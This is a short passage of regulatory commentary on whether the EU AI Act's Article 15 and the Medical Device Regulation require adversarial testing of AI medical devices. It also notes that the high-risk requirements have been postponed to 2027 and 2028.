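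It also says that the EU's AI Act has no specific requirement for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is true in the narrow sense that Article 15 prescribes no particular test, but the article does require high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. A manufacturer would struggle to show that these measures work without testing them. Article 15 does not name replay or hardware faults, though its general cybersecurity requirement could cover both.

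These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices. Until then, manufacturers of these devices must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which Abtahi also says lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing.
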